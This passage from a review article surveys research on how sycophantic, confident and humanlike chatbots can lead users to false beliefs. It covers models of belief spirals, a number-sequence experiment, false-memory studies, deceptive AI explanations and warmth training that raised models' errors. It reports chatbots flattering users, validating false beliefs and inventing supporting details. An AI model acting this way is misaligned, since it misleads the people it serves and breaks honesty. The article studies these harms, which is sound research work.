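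When the chatbot could report only true facts, warned users spiralled more often the more sycophantic it was, rather than most often at moderate sycophancy. The truthful chatbot also misled them more effectively than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones. The numbers above fit this, since even a fully sycophantic truthful chatbot backs a false opinion only 64% of the time, so to the user it looks much like an honest source reporting bad news.

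The warned user's position has been compared to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics by Kamenica and Gentzkow. Suppose a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor can design an investigation that implicates all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it implicates, or 60% of defendants. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly, but still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

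### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies a milder form of sycophancy. A simulated user has several hypotheses about a pattern she is trying to work out. She tells the chatbot one of them, *h\**, chosen with probability proportional to how strongly she believes it. An unbiased chatbot would then give her an example from the real world. The sycophantic one gives her an example of the kind she would see if *h\** were true, and she treats it as independent evidence.

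They prove that, on average, this leaves her beliefs exactly where they were. Let p(h) be her current belief in a hypothesis *h*, and *d* an example the chatbot might give. Her average belief in *h* after one reply is

Σ_d [ p(d | h) p(h) ÷ Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′) ] × [ Σ_h\* p(d | h\*) p(h\*) ]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule, which gives her new belief if she sees *d*. The second is the probability that the chatbot produces *d*, given how often she names each hypothesis. The second bracket equals the denominator of the first, so the two cancel and leave Σ_d p(d | h) p(h). Since the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1, this equals p(h), the belief she began with.

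For instance, suppose she is 60% sure of rule A over rule B, and that a certain kind of example turns up 60% of the time under A and 40% under B. The chance that she gets one is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and it raises her belief in A to 69%. Otherwise her belief falls to 50%. The average of the two outcomes is still 60%. (With the fully sycophantic chatbot of Chandra and colleagues it would creep up to 61.5%, because that chatbot validates her every time.)

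Each user moves away from 60%, though, becoming more and more certain of one rule or the other as the examples accumulate. Out of 100 such users, about 60 end up sure of A and 40 sure of B, regardless of which rule is correct. As a group they know no more than they did at the start, but nearly all of them now feel certain. The proof doesn't require the user to have confirmation bias or a wish to be right. Her only mistake is to assume that examples based on her own guess come from the world.

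### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. In the original, participants see 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind it by proposing other triples. Most propose triples that fit their guess. Someone who thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, learns that it fits the rule, and becomes more confident, although the actual rule is "increasing numbers".

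In the new version the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots:

| What the chatbot did | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random triples of even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
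| Gave triples that fitted the rule but not the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about which triples to give | 11.8% |
| Gave triples that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions (the default) | 5.9% |

People who got random triples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Users of the default chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first and last rounds, though hardly any of them were right. Confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who got triples chosen to fit their guess, and fell by 56.8 points among those who got random triples. That large drop was a healthy reaction in this game because most first guesses were wrong.

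Every triple on the random, fitting and non-fitting lists satisfied the rule, so any chatbots that misled people did so through their choice of true examples. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that selected truths can mislead than a simulation can.

According to the theory, triples that contradicted the guess should have helped people find the rule much more often than triples that confirmed it, but the difference (14.1% against 8.4%) could be due to chance. The default chatbot did worse than contradicting triples, but the difference was only just significant, on a one-sided test. The striking comparison with random triples was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it in advance as a test of their hypothesis.

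Dropout also differed between the groups, with 16.1% of participants in the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People whose guesses keep failing may get frustrated and leave, and those who stay may be better at the puzzle. This probably doesn't explain the main result. If a similar share of the random group gave no final rule, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the correct rule.

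Batista and Griffiths departed from their registered plan by recovering partial answers from people who had not finished, partly to reduce this problem, and by changing the statistical test. They also acknowledge that the task is abstract and that participants had little at stake. The typical participant finished in under six minutes. It is also unclear whether agreeableness explains the default chatbot's choice of triples. A program that continues text will tend to follow 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 whether or not the user has guessed "going up by two".

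### A simulated conversation about a missed lunch

In the models described so far, each chatbot reply is a single fact. Dohnány and colleagues, whose comparison with *folie à deux* appeared earlier, simulated whole conversations. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The user began by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether it was deliberate. After 10 turns, a third copy of the model rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10.

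Across 300 conversations, more paranoid user messages predicted more paranoid chatbot replies (coefficient 0.45), and more paranoid replies predicted more paranoid user messages in the next turn (0.37). The analysis controlled for each speaker's own previous level of paranoia and for the pairing of personas.

The first of these findings is informative about real chatbots, because a real chatbot wrote the replies. The second is much weaker evidence about real users, because the same program also played the user. A language model continues the text it receives, so it will tend to pick up a paranoid tone whichever part it is playing. A person whose chatbot suggested that the lunch was a plot might get more suspicious, or might dismiss the idea and stop chatting. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can show little about human thinking, and offer the study as groundwork for controlled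 tests.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same feedback in real conversations. They fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from 19 people whose chats showed delusional thinking. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with time. The model fitted significantly better when influence could run both ways than when it ran only from user to chatbot. A feedback loop would produce this result, but timing alone can't prove causation. Most of these people also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

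The strongest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on itself, which Chandra and colleagues left out. Its delusional messages made its later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect lasted longer than any between the two speakers. The simulated chatbot in the vaccine example has no memory, so if the user voices a doubt about her theory, it will back the doubt. When Brooks voiced doubt, ChatGPT didn't back it. A chatbot that keeps to its earlier claims could be harder to escape than one that only agrees with the user's latest message.

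### Is an ideal reasoner at risk?

Chandra and colleagues argue that no one can resist a sycophantic chatbot better than the ideal reasoner in their model. If even that reasoner can spiral, it should be no surprise that real people do, though this argument depends on what "ideal" means.

The naive user calculates perfectly but starts from a false belief about where the replies come from. Her case shows that a user can be misled without miscalculating. Her mistake about the source is understandable, but it is the kind that epistemic vigilance is supposed to catch.

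The warned user is closer to an ideal reasoner, and probability theory limits how often she can become confident in the falsehood. If she starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly, she can reach 99% confidence in it in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible. Anyone who is 99% sure of many things should expect to be wrong about roughly 1% of them. The simulations show that sycophancy can raise her risk above the impartial baseline at particular rates, but they don't show that an ideal reasoner is in serious danger. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small rate matters when a billion people use chatbots. A small real rate would matter, but the rates in their simulations depend on numbers they chose by hand.

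They say that other choices would change the overall rates but not the pattern. But the starting belief affects more than the rates. Someone who gives an idea a one-in-a-million chance needs 46 net validations to become 99% sure of it, and under the rule in step 1 she would voice it only about once in a million rounds. The model is therefore better at explaining how someone settles an open question wrongly than how someone comes to believe they have overturned mathematics. Real people do bring up unlikely ideas, often because those ideas would be wonderful if true.

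The simulated user also has no contact with anyone outside the chat. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti object that real people form their views with others, and simulate a network of chatbot users who also influence each other. Without help, the group kept the false belief, but a few well-connected "teachers" who were learning the truth led it to abandon that belief. This result largely follows from the model's assumptions, because the teachers move steadily towards the truth whatever anyone says and the others keep listening to them, whereas people with delusions often stop listening.

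Outside information helps more when each piece is stronger evidence. Suppose the vaccine user also sees random true facts elsewhere, each as weak as the chatbot's. Since 60% point toward the truth and 40% away from it, five of them move her, on average, as far as one sycophantic reply. If she is already convinced and the chatbot always validates her, she would need more than five such facts per reply to recover. A good critic's objection is much stronger evidence. The invented friend from the discussion of epistemic vigilance agreed with 90% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, so an objection from that friend divides the odds that an idea is good by seven. Three independent objections would more than cancel twelve validations.

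Other models of belief give different answers about mild sycophancy. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as something that drifts continuously. Writing L for the logarithm of the odds of the false belief, the simplest version of their equation is

dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh L

The first term is the push from the chatbot's agreement. Its strength, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The second term is the user's tendency to drift back to doubt, which *r* controls. When the user is nearly undecided, sinh L is almost equal to L, so the push is stronger only if *a* is greater than 2r. Below that threshold, the user returns to being undecided however long the conversation lasts. Above it, she settles on one side, at about 84% confidence if *r* is 0.5 and *a* is 1.5. The user in Chandra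 and colleagues' model has no tendency to drift back to doubt, which helps explain why even a little sycophancy harms her. Nobody has measured *r* in real users.

Ghosh and colleagues also summarise a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot grows more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. A model with a fixed π may therefore understate the danger from a product whose developer keeps adjusting it to please users.

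Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach a more reassuring result. In their model, the chatbot has useful information of its own but slants it towards the user's view. A user who correctly estimates the slant can adjust for it, so only users who underestimate it remain biased. This model differs from that of Chandra and colleagues in what a sycophantic reply contains. An experienced user can recover an informed answer from a slanted version of it, but not from a reply that would have been the same whatever the truth was. Real chatbots presumably give both kinds of reply. In an accompanying experiment with 1,500 people, sycophantic advice on 30 decision tasks brought people with opposite leanings closer together on average, which counts against treating the simulated user as an upper limit for real ones.

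Several conclusions don't depend on the chosen numbers. Someone who reasons correctly can become sure of a falsehood by mistaking an echo of their own view for independent evidence. This can happen even if the chatbot says only true things, as long as it selects them to suit the user, and the number puzzle showed a similar effect in people. Knowing about sycophancy helps because the user can then give agreement little weight and disagreement a lot. The specific rates do depend on the model's assumptions. A spiral rate of 0.5 describes a user with one question, no one else to consult and a chatbot that always agrees, so it doesn't predict how many real users will come to believe something false.

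The models also explain false confidence better than delusion. Twelve validations make the vaccine user 99% sure, but twelve reports in the other direction would bring her back to 50%, whereas a delusion would survive them. None of these simulated users has a fault in belief checking, a charged feeling that needs explaining or a week of lost sleep, so the models can show how an ordinary person might become very confident in a false belief, but not why some people keep it after the evidence turns against it.

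## Experiments on fluent, confident and humanlike replies

Unlike the simulated users in those models, who responded only to the content of a reply, real readers also respond to its style. A chatbot writes clear, confident and friendly prose whether or not what it says is true. Psychologists can measure the effect of style by showing people statements or replies written in different styles and asking how likely each one is to be true.

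### Repetition and ease of reading

People tend to take fluency, the ease with which a text can be read and understood, as a sign of truth. The best-studied way to make a statement more fluent is to repeat it. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked college students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements from 1 to 7 on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. One statement was that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925. Twenty statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about the same.

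Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. Relying on familiarity is often reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people tend to choose trustworthy friends and newspapers, so a claim they have come across before is somewhat more likely to be true.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, on whether repeating a statement makes it seem truer. Some small studies with weak results appeared to have gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which would place the average repeated statement above roughly 64% of new ones.

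The size of the illusory truth effect depends on what people do when they first see a statement. It was 0.47 when they read the statement, but 0.10, which could be chance, when they had to judge whether it was true. It was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia (0.41). Rewording the statements did not weaken the effect, although few studies had tested that. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising, though by less each time.

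A long chat has several of the features that favour the effect. The chatbot repeatedly restates the user's idea in slightly different words, and a user who is enjoying the conversation may not consider whether each sentence is true. The woman with the leap-year theory could read her own claim 50 times in an evening. But Ye and colleagues also note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. Repetition should therefore strengthen her belief in a supporting detail, such as a made-up crash in a leap year, more than her belief that she has overturned economics.

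Evidence that legible print makes statements seem truer is weaker. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in colours that were easy to read on a white background, such as dark blue, and others were in paler colours, such as yellow. Students judged the legible statements true more often. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put the effect at only about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repetition.

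Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found in two online studies that high-contrast text had no effect on how true participants judged statements to be. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked. A clean typeface probably adds little to a chatbot's credibility. Well-organised prose might add more, but colour experiments don't test that.

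### Whether knowledge protects people

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that repetition misleads people only about things they don't know. It compared two accounts of how people judge a false statement, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, they search their memory only if they aren't relying on fluency.

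Let K be the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that she relies on fluency and so answers "true", and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. If knowledge comes first, she wrongly accepts the statement with probability

(1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

If fluency comes first, the probability is

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

As an invented example, suppose K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. Under both accounts, she accepts the statement 10% of the time when it is new. After repetition, she accepts it 12% of the time if knowledge comes first and 28% of the time if fluency comes first.

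Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the second account better. More recent work is less clear. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, ran three experiments and again found signs that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. However, they could not reject the first account if they assumed that people find it easier to recognise a true statement than to refute a false one. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) made that assumption and included obviously implausible false statements. Its two experiments, with 324 people, favoured the account in which knowledge comes first.

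Knowledge therefore seems to protect people partly, and more so when the falsehood is glaring. It does not stop repetition from making claims on contested subjects more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports this effect in people who accept climate science. A user who knows some economics may still find a wrong claim about markets more believable after reading it many times, though the effect is probably weaker than for a user who knows none.

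### What a model knows and what users think it knows

When a language model chooses among four possible answers, it computes a probability for each. The probability of the chosen answer, which researchers call the model's confidence, is a fairly good guide to whether that answer is right. But chatbot users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the user. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the model was right. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together (their velocity). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia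 questions.

The researchers looked for two gaps between the model's confidence and the participants'. One concerned calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. They sorted the estimates into bands and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in band) × |average confidence in band − accuracy in band|

For example, if people rate a set of answers 90% likely to be right but only 60% are, that set adds 0.3 times its share of all answers to the error. The error was much larger for participants than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants were overconfident in the models.

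The other gap was in discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
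| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, and the explanations conveyed very little of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted bare answers least. But long explanations did not help them spot errors, as discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

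How certain the model sounded strongly affected participants, who were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers did not improve. Most knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not tell them which answer was right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

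The size of the overconfidence depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure of, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Someone who asks mostly easy questions would be right to trust a chatbot more, and newer models answer more of the hard ones correctly. But as errors become rarer, users get less practice noticing them. A person who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one will accept the remaining errors as readily as the correct answers.

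### Wording that admits uncertainty

Chatbots could prevent some false beliefs by expressing uncertainty more often, if people take it seriously. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrasing ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

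A hedge helps only if it is attached to a wrong reply. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first hedged all the replies they knew to be wrong and no others. Acceptance of the wrong replies fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the system instead hedged according to its own uncertainty, 69% of its hedges were on wrong replies. Hedging lowered acceptance of those replies by about 16 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, and lowered acceptance of the hedged correct replies by 37 points.

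These figures imply that for every 100 hedges, people would have accepted about 11 fewer wrong replies and 11 fewer right ones. Acceptance of errors the system did not flag rose from 56% to 62%. That rise may be noise, but when a system sometimes hedges, people could reasonably take an unhedged reply as a sign of high confidence.

Current chatbots' expressions of doubt often fail to match their internal confidence, according to work by Yona and colleagues cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt" raise trust even in wrong answers. Listeners have some reason to believe a person who says "without doubt", because that person risks looking foolish later, but a chatbot doesn't face that risk.

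*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises mixed findings on citations, which point the user to something outside the chat. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the cited source barely supports the claim. Users have to open the source to check the claim, and they can mistake seeing a link for having checked it.

### Misleading explanations

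Steyvers and colleagues showed participants honest attempts to explain an answer, but an explanation for a false claim can do more harm. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people rated how strongly they believed true and false news headlines, then saw an AI system's verdict and reasons and rated the headlines again. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones. People's ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after deceptive explanations than with no feedback.

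The explanations also misled people more than a wrong label of "true" or "false" with no explanation. Explanations that had no logical bearing on the headline were less convincing, so readers weren't responding to length alone, but this doesn't protect them from a false explanation that is logically valid. The researchers had set the system up to deceive. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, but they can also make up support for a false claim.

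### False memories

Chatbots can also change what people remember. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although they had come on foot.

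Participants answered the questions in a written survey, with a chatbot that only read them out, or with a chatbot that also replied to their answers. The researchers had told this second chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce what they said. If someone confirmed that the camera was there, it praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. A control group answered no questions before the memory test. The table shows the share of the five false details that each group remembered as real.

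| Interview | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that replied and agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeing chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as no interview, and a week later participants were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. By then the ratio had fallen to 1.8, because the control group's memories had become less accurate too. The chatbot that only asked questions initially produced no more false memories than the survey, so using a chatbot made little difference by itself. The added harm came from the agreement and the invented detail, though the experiment can't separate the two. Participants also believed they were talking to a police system, which may have made its confirmation more persuasive.

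*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) extended this to ordinary reading. The 180 participants read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A summary containing subtle misinformation increased false memories, and a misleading conversation increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the study tested memory immediately, used material that had no personal importance to participants, and gave them no other sources to compare it with.

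People remember their own lives better than a stranger's robbery and have other evidence of what happened, but they also discuss their lives with chatbots for much longer. A user who asks whether a colleague's remark last month was a threat may get back a more detailed account of the scene than they typed in. If they later remember the chatbot's version, their memory will seem to support their suspicion. No experiment has tested this with users' own memories.

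### ELIZA and why people see minds in programs

Chatbots also differ from printed summaries in that they seem to be someone. Weizenbaum's ELIZA gave people the same impression with a very simple method. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up using that keyword's rule, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the pieces into a template. If a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could reply "your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

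Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychotherapist because the program could play it without any knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum had expected people to see through this, and he was startled by how quickly they, including his secretary, became emotionally involved. He was also startled that psychiatrists thought such a program could one day treat patients.

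In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was which. They took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Because the judges knew that one of the two was a machine, the test shows how well a program can pass for a person but doesn't show how many users believe their chatbot is a person.

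The most influential theory of why people anthropomorphize comes from Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who proposed in 2007 that it depends on three factors. The first is how readily people draw on what they know about being human, which is more than they know about being a machine. The second is the wish to understand and predict what something will do, and the third is the wish for company. A chatbot engages all three because it writes like a person, its replies are hard to predict, and it is available to someone who has nobody else to talk to.

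Features of the chatbot's text strengthen the first factor. Augustin and colleagues mention replies that suggest the chatbot has inner states, past experiences, a social position or a body, and habits such as asking polite or casual questions. On the second factor, Waytz and colleagues found in experiments published in 2010 that people attributed more of a mind to gadgets that behaved unpredictably. This may help explain why some users see a glitch or an odd reply as a sign of a hidden self.

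Loneliness has received the most attention. In 2008 Epley and colleagues gave 20 people descriptions of four gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that runs away so its owner has to get up. Lonelier people saw more human traits in the gadgets, with a correlation of 0.53, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. In another experiment, they gave volunteers a fake personality test and told some of them that they would probably end up alone. These volunteers then expressed more belief in ghosts, angels and other supernatural agents than those given a cheerful forecast.

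Jennifer Bartz and colleagues repeated the gadget study in 2016 with 178 people and again found that lonely people saw more human traits in the gadgets. Asking people to think about someone close to them reduced this tendency, which suggests that the need for company is a cause. But anxiety about being abandoned predicted it better than loneliness did. This result, like Chail's case, makes it unwise to look only for users who live alone.

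None of those experiments involved chatbots. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, as the theory predicts. Overall, the chatbot did not significantly change participants' relationships or social health.

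### How many people think chatbots are conscious

Survey results vary widely depending on the question. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About two-thirds attributed at least some capacity to it, and people who used it more rated that capacity higher. But the two-thirds includes everyone who chose anything above the bottom of the scale, even people who merely thought the idea couldn't be ruled out.

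In a survey the same year by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, about 20% of US adults said that some existing AI was sentient. In a 2024 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, the median American put the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed at 5%, and the median AI researcher put it at 1%. The Collective Intelligence Project reported in 2025 that about a third of its international respondents had at some time felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That question combines two different experiences, and someone can briefly have either one and still believe that the program feels nothing.

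These figures predate the current generation of models, but they show that thinking a chatbot might be conscious is common, and therefore a poor sign of delusion. A belief shared by a fifth of adults would also probably not meet the DSM-5 definition of a delusion, which requires that almost everyone else disagree. The users who worry clinicians probably differ in being certain that a chatbot is conscious, or in believing that this consciousness has chosen them. A later section covers how often chatbots claim to be sentient in long conversations.

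### Whether humanlike replies are more believable

Someone who sees a chatbot as a person might be more willing to believe it. Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90, who got answers from a simulated language model. The answers appeared as text, with or without a voice reading them aloud, and the system called itself "I" or "the system". People who heard the voice thought the system was more humanlike and its information more accurate. When the system called itself "I", its information also seemed more accurate and less risky to rely on, but only for one of the topics.

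Other results go against the idea. Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people what mental abilities a language model had, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought it intelligent took more of its advice. Those who thought it conscious did not take more, and those who credited it with feelings and other experiences took somewhat less. This makes sense, since people have no particular reason to think that something with feelings will be right about facts, and may even expect it to be moody or biased.

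Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries had open conversations with a chatbot. More humanlike design made people see the chatbot as more human, but it didn't consistently make them trust it or use it more. Some design choices that increased reported trust in Brazil had the opposite effect in Japan. When people explained what made a chatbot seem human, they talked more about how the conversation flowed and whether the chatbot understood their point of view than about consciousness.

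Humanlike wording doesn't always increase trust. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedging, the more personal wording made people trust the system less, and rightly so. People use language to express doubt as well as to win trust, and a humanlike chatbot might do either.

The experiments measured trust in factual information and advice, which may be the wrong outcome for studying people who believe that a chatbot loves them. Their belief is about the chatbot itself, so if they ask whether it has feelings, a warm voice saying "I do" both makes the claim and seems to be evidence for it. Research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice can't show how persuasive they find it when it says it has feelings.

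### What training for warmth does to a model

Besides affecting readers, style can also affect whether a reply is true. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each of the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing its content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

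The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates started between 4% and 35% and rose by between 4.9 percentage points (trivia) and 8.6 points (medicine). Ibrahim and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, but the average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points. In an example on the study's project page, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and go on to discuss how it could help.

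The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question, either describing the user's feelings or stating a wrong answer that the user believed.

| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

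In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model says the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model says it is sorry the user feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so training had not simply damaged them. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference. Three models trained on cold, blunt versions of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better. The study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, also reports a test in which the researchers only instructed two models to be warm. Errors still rose, by as much as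 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief, but less consistently than after training.

Their explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns one habit from human text also learns the other. The cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, so other explanations are possible. Still, the cold models stayed as accurate or improved, which shows that changing a model's style doesn't have to make it less accurate. Developers might be able to train a model to be kind and still disagree, as good doctors do, but this study didn't try that.

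The models answered single questions and no users took part, so the study provides no direct evidence about belief. The results are still worrying, because someone who is unhappy and has a mistaken idea is likely to prefer a warm chatbot, and in these tests warmth reduced accuracy most in roughly those circumstances.

### From volunteers to delusions

Most of these experiments asked healthy people to rate a statement once, within an hour of reading it. A higher rating doesn't show that a person would act on the belief, let alone that they have a delusion. People can rate a statement 5 out of 7 for truth and soon forget it. A delusion also persists despite contrary evidence, which hardly any of the experiments presented. Some of the studies that Ye and colleagues combined did mark particular statements as false when people first saw them. Healthy readers took this into account and, on average,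 later rated those statements as less true than new ones.

The experiments are also too small to find rare reactions. Suppose a chatbot would cause one person in a thousand to start losing contact with reality. A study of 200 randomly chosen people would have an 82% chance of including no such person. Even if it included one, that person would barely change the average, and the session would probably end before anything happened. Chan and colleagues' interviews took 10 to 20 minutes, whereas Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours. It isn't safe to multiply the effect of a short session by the extra time, because each repetition adds less than the one before.

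Short experiments can show which features of a reply make ordinary people more likely to believe it, because random assignment rules out the possibility that credulous people chose a different chatbot. Long explanations, confident wording and repetition all increase belief in a claim without making it any truer, and a humanlike manner sometimes increases belief too. The effects are modest, and the claims tested were already plausible. These effects could contribute to a delusion if a conversation moved in small steps, each plausible to someone who had accepted the one before. Brooks's conversation did begin with an ordinary question about pi.

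Researchers could test this without making anyone ill. They could have volunteers develop a harmless false theory with a chatbot over several days, vary the chatbot's warmth or confidence, and then present clear evidence against the theory. The important measurement would be how firmly volunteers held on to the theory after seeing the evidence, because that is closer to the definition of a delusion than how strongly they had believed it beforehand.

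## Experiments on agreement, flattery and persuasion

In the mathematical models, users spiralled because the chatbot agreed with them. Researchers have since tested how agreement affects real people by randomly assigning them to chatbots that validate or challenge their views and measuring what they think afterwards. Most of these chatbots were ordinary models instructed to agree or disagree.

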